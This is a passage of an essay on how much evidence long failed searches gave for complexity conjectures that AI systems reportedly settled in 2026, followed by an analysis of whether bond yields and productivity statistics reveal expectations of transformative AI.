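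So the failure to find a fast algorithm was poor evidence for ETH itself but decent evidence for a weaker claim. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and the paper shows that many results that depended on ETH still follow from it, with very slightly weaker exponents.

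### Walking along the edges

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan when results and resource use are proportional to the amounts chosen, for example how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges until it reaches the best corner. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built examples on which Dantzig's version visits exponentially many corners.

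In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method for linear programming that is fast in every case, but the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. A *strongly polynomial* method would need no more steps for thousand-digit numbers than for two-digit ones. People looked for one for 47 years. They had some encouragement from Éva Tardos, who in the 1980s found a method that works when the coefficients in the constraints are small, however long the other numbers are.

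On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial method for linear programming and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a polytope. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, reported both results in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) and said they settled the two big open problems of her field.

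Many people had looked for a rule for choosing the next edge that would make the simplex method fast in every case, and had failed. We now know that no rule could have worked, because on some solids even the shortest route along the edges is too long. Together, the two results show that those failures were reliable evidence about the simplex method but misleading evidence about linear programming in general.

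### A plus sign instead of a minus

A square table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds its determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for a table with n rows.

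In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method using additions and multiplications can compute it with a number of operations bounded by a fixed power of n. Specialists write this as VP ≠ VNP. VP is the class of expressions that can be computed within such a bound. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members.

Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant right on November 23, 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^((log n)^(4/3)), again leaving out a constant in the exponent. That equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but slowly, since the exponent only reaches 10 when n is 2^1,000. This minimum is still far below the number of operations the best known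 methods need.

People had better grounds for this conjecture than the failure to find a shortcut. Valiant had shown that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, and Seinosuke Toda later showed that a whole hierarchy of further problems reduces to it. A general fast method for the permanent would have solved all of those problems quickly too, so every failure to find a fast method for any of them was also evidence for the conjecture.

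### The plateau at 2.37

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω, and it is at least 2 because the answer alone has n² entries. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the best known exponent as 2.376 by 1990, 2.371339 by 2024 and 2.371177 in August 2026.

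The true exponent is exactly 9/4, though someone who looked only at that list might have concluded that it was about 2.37. In 36 years people had covered about 4% of the distance from 2.376 to the true value. OpenAI published a method with exponent 2.25 in October, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page proof from November that no method can have a lower exponent. Outside researchers re-proved the October result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

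Few specialists thought the plateau was the limit. Bill Gasarch thought 2.37117 "too ugly a constant to be optimal", as he recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). A better reason for doubt was that most of the records since 1990 refined a single method, and in 2014 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved that a broad family of such refinements could never get below 2.3078. Because the failures had a known common cause, more years of the same work added almost no evidence that a faster algorithm did not exist.

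The expected answer, 2, was also wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remembers colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in it, although he saw no strong argument for it. They were confident partly because nobody had found an obstacle that would keep the exponent above 2. But hardly anyone knew how to look for one. Maier reports that the best lower bounds before November were of the form 2.5 × n², which cannot show that the exponent exceeds 2, and Aaronson had expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be not much easier than proving that P ≠ NP. Researchers with such weak tools would have found no obstacle even if one existed.

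Gasarch had not considered that there might be a proof. In October he would have predicted that somebody would beat 2.25 or that it would stand for a long time, "perhaps 23 days or 35 days given current AI", in which case he would start to think it was optimal.

### The odds experts gave

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80%, ETH 70% and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) 25%. SETH concerns demands that name k switches instead of three, and holds that the best possible method gets ever closer to needing 2^n steps as k grows. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH. Williams had given that outcome a probability of 30%. One result can't show whether he was well calibrated.

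Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. His prediction held for ten years. Belief in these assumptions came largely from the methods people had tried. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, note that backtracking, local search and a polynomial-based technique all run into the same limit as k grows, which led researchers to conjecture that the limit was real. Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, tells students that they must know the existing techniques to understand why people believe ETH and SETH.

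Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who thought P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Nobody can check those answers yet, because the question is still open. The percentages also don't show how sure each person was.

The refutation of ETH should raise estimates of the probability that P = NP, by more than one might expect. If P = NP, then ETH is false, so Williams's 30% for "ETH is false" includes his 20% for "P = NP". Someone with those estimates who learned only that ETH is false should raise the probability of P = NP to 20/30, or 67%. Aaronson's estimate moved far less. He writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. If he reached 95% only by learning that ETH is false, he must have given ETH a probability of just 40% beforehand.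 Perhaps he did, or perhaps he thinks the new method is too slow to have much to do with P = NP.

### Which failures to trust

| Question | Length of search | Common expectation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 3-SAT take exponential time? | 55 years | Yes | No, but only just |
| Does linear programming have a strongly polynomial method? | 47 years | No firm consensus | Yes |
| Does the permanent have a short computation? | 47 years | No | No |
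| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 57 years | 2 | 2.25 |

The length of the search doesn't separate the good inferences from the bad ones. Decades spent on variations of one idea provide much less opportunity for a discovery than the number of years suggests. The variety of approaches helped to diagnose the plateau in matrix multiplication, but variety doesn't guarantee a good inference. People had attacked 3-SAT in at least three quite different ways, and a fourth still worked.

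An independent reason to expect a barrier seems to have mattered more. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed various conjectures. For P ≠ NP he listed the long failed search, but found it more compelling that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve everything in NP. He had no such argument for ETH. He also lacked one, and wished he had one, for two other conjectures: that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM) in substantially fewer than n² steps, or all the shortest routes in a network (APSP) in substantially fewer than n³. The ETH, 3SUM and APSP conjectures were all disproved in October. A fourth conjecture he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and he scored the result as "1-for-4".

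The conjectures also differed in how much improvement they ruled out. The 3SUM conjecture ruled out any improvement on the best known exponent, so Anthropic's n^1.9992 was enough to refute it, even though that saves only about 1% on a list of a million numbers. ETH allowed slightly more improvement. Valiant's conjecture allowed far more, because the best known methods for the permanent took about 2^n steps and even vastly faster ones could have been consistent with it. A long failed search is weak evidence that the best known algorithm can't be improved, but much better evidence that an enormously faster one isn't easy to find.

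These four cases are a small sample, and they are listed only because somebody solved them. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release solved 372 problems, under 10% of the problems the company gave its AI. The solved problems are unlikely to be a fair sample, because one algorithm is enough to refute a claim that no fast method exists, while confirming the claim takes a proof about every possible method. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 such claims are true, and that AI settles 20% of the false ones but only 2% of the true ones. It will then produce 20 refutations and 18 confirmations, so more than half of the settled claims will be false even though only a tenth of all the claims are.

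P versus NP is still unsolved. On November 24 Fortnow judged it "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson wrote the next day that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

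## Interest rates and growth figures do not show it

Investors can lose a great deal of money by misjudging the future, so some economists look for signs of transformative AI in the bond market. They argue that if it were near, people would expect to be either far richer or dead soon. Either way, people would save less, which would raise long-term interest rates. Rates have gone up since 2021, but only to a level that was normal twenty-five years ago.

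### Why a boom or a disaster should raise rates

Suppose you can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation. Next year's money is worth less to you because you are impatient and might not live to spend it. You will also probably be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. The rate at which you are just willing to lend satisfies

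(1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−1/σ) = 1

Here ρ is your impatience, which economists call time preference, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. The last quantity, σ, measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. If σ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If it is 0.5, they value it a quarter as much. For small yearly rates, the equation is close to

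r = ρ + g/σ + δ

With a time preference of 1%, a σ of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. The same rise in growth would lift the rate from 2% to 6% if σ were 2, and from 5% to 21% if σ were 0.5. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so in this model the faster growth adds at least four percentage points to the rate. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five points whatever σ is.

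Share prices are harder to interpret. A boom might raise profits, but extinction would make shares worthless, so the prospect of a boom would raise prices and the prospect of extinction would lower them.

### Growth forecasts and bond yields

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) tests whether real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Earlier studies had mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation is changing quickly. The paper instead uses bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are already real rates, and professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries.

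When forecasters raised their estimate of yearly growth by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the data and the period, with an average of 0.53. If that held for a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10%, rates would rise by about 4.2 points. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point from one survey to the next. Changes in growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes.

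In the original online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates over 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were radically underestimating it. By December 2024 they were arguing that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, according to the abstract reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025).

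Rates have risen since their lows of 2020 and 2021. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. With a time preference of 1% and a σ of 1, that rate fits an ordinary growth rate of 1.75%. Halperin thinks rates at this level rule out the possibility that investors confidently expect 30% growth, his benchmark for transformative AI, but he says it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expect 5%.

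Interest rates are an even weaker sign of investors' expectations if investors think a boom is possible but not certain. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, and its payment adds very little to that average in futures where the owner is dead or extremely rich, so the price mostly reflects the futures in which nothing dramatic happens. The table gives the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, assuming the same time preference and σ as before and 2% growth unless a boom comes.

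| Probability investors give the event | Growth jumps to 10% after ten years | Extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

If investors saw a one in ten chance of extinction from AI by the 2050s, the yield would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. Rates move by more than that for reasons nobody understands. For example, estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020–21, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) call a puzzle in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. Today's yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom or a disaster, but we can't infer from them whether investors put the chance at zero or at one in four.

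### What happens when a new model comes out

A more sensitive test is whether bond yields move when investors get news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this test to the release dates of major AI models. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. By July 2026, the paper covered 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a new model.

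They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, adjusting for releases that came close together. Yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. To test whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. With a window of 15 days on each side, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4%. With the full 30 days it was 13%, which is weak evidence.

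They also split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, which is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this would total nearly 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of risk. Andrews and Farboodi admit that these numbers may seem surprisingly large, and they discuss several other explanations. Because AI news moves bonds that have no direct connection with AI, they conclude that investors take the possibility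 of transformative AI seriously.

Christensen and Rudebusch object that a window of several weeks includes a lot of unrelated news. They counted only the three days around each of 26 releases, and still found that estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. The two studies agree on the direction, although they share most of their dates. The release of new models doesn't seem to be what has pushed rates up since 2021.

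Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their developers can copy, but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. If AI news pushes yields in both directions, their overall level could hardly change even if investors care a great deal about the news.

### Can investors see it coming?

Interest rates are indirect evidence because they depend on what investors believe about AI, and investors have never experienced anything like transformative AI. In February 2026 an essay describing a future in which AI wipes out white-collar jobs went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin takes the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he also found the essay's economics unconvincing, and if the essay did move prices, many investors can't have had a settled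 view of their own. He also notes that people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars on the belief that transformative AI is close, so people on both sides of the question have money at risk.

Ordinary interest rates are stronger evidence against transformative AI arriving soon if investors are likely to notice it in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within 20 years. Suppose also that the probability that investors would already have pushed rates far up is 50% if it will arrive by then, and 5% if it won't. Ordinary rates then lower the chance of arrival from 50% to 34%. If investors have a 20% chance of noticing in time, instead of 50%, the chance of arrival falls only to 46%.

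Even investors who foresee transformative AI may struggle to profit from it. Someone who expects extinction gains only by borrowing and spending beforehand, and few banks will lend much for that. Someone who expects a boom can bet against bonds, but may collect the winnings when everyone is rich and money matters less. The usual reply is that a trader needs only to wait for other investors to change their minds. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rose from 2.75% to 4%, its price would fall by about 30%, giving anyone who had bet against it a large profit. But a trader who bets ten years too early may run out of money before other investors change their minds.

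Rates also rise if ordinary people save less, so the argument doesn't depend only on traders. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people respond to news about how long they will live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a genetic test result, or the arrival of a life-saving treatment nearby, is much more persuasive than a forecast about AI.

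### Booms that leave rates low

Interest rates might stay low even if everyone saw the boom coming, which is a harder problem for the argument. The formula treats the whole economy as one person who gets richer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which households fare differently. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Those who rely on safe bonds may gain little or see their wages fall, so they still want to save. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the reverse. In that model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand.

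Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when the future might go badly. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred from the scale of AI investment that long-run growth should average about 7%, but with a lot of risk. In their model this raises the safe rate by only about half a point, whereas the simple formula, with a σ of 1, would add about five points for a rise in growth from 2% to 7%. If Wachter and Wachter are right, investors could already expect a boom and bond yields would barely show it.

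Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The type of growth does matter. In the formula, growth raises rates because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If AI creates a stream of new things worth buying, such as cures for diseases, an extra dollar may stay as valuable as ever, and people would then have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but point out that the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

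AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably already pushes interest rates up directly, even if no household has changed its plans. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of around $27 billion. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations, because faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer and so lower its yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern.

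Chow and colleagues' argument still works against the claim that investors as a group are confident of explosive, widely shared growth within the next couple of decades. It is much weaker against the claim that such growth will happen. It has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible, since investors who were certain that somebody would build it in 2100 would have no reason to demand a higher interest rate on a 30-year loan today.

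### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

Bond yields depend on expectations, while productivity figures measure output per hour of work already done. If AI were transforming the economy now, productivity should be growing much faster than usual, and it isn't.

Economists have seen this before with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for years, yet productivity growth had slowed from nearly 3% a year before 1973 to about half that. It did not return to nearly 3% a year until about 1995, partly because the computer industry had become much more productive and partly because other companies had learned to use its products. Growth slowed again after about 2004. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, notes that the trend from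 2004 to 2019 was the same as from 1984 to 1996.

The economic historian Paul David compared the slow productivity gains from computers with those from electric power. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson expect something similar with AI. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and the costs show up in the statistics before the benefits.

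Solow was right about the effects of computers up to 1987. Anyone who had concluded that computers would never raise productivity would have been wrong within ten years. But the episode doesn't show that every disappointing technology is merely late, since people remember Solow's paradox mainly because productivity later rose.

The latest American productivity figures are good but not extraordinary. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the official figure for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%, with only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts that at 2.1%. Together the two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters.

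Productivity growth of 2.1% in a year is about 0.6 points above the trend of 2004 to 2019. AI might have caused all of the difference, but growth often differs from its trend by that much for other reasons. Another approach is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. Using a survey from November 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that these savings might have raised productivity by about 1.1% in total since ChatGPT's release two years earlier. That is roughly half a point a year, if workers judged their savings correctly and used the time for more work.

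Forecasts differ far more than these estimates. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 prediction that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by about 0.7 points over ten years. He multiplied the share of work AI would take over by the savings on that work, so the result depends heavily on what AI can do. In Wachter and Wachter's own scenarios, AI adds a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

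We can't tell from current figures which forecast is right, because a fast-growing effect starts out small. If AI had added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2023 and its contribution had doubled every year, it would be adding 0.8 points in 2026, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The 2026 figure would be the same whether the contribution then stayed at 0.8 points or kept doubling and reached 12.8 points in 2030.

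The figures rule out the claim that AI has already transformed the American economy, since nobody could overlook 10% growth, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do. Productivity was growing at a fairly ordinary rate in the months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof in number theory adds almost nothing to output per hour.
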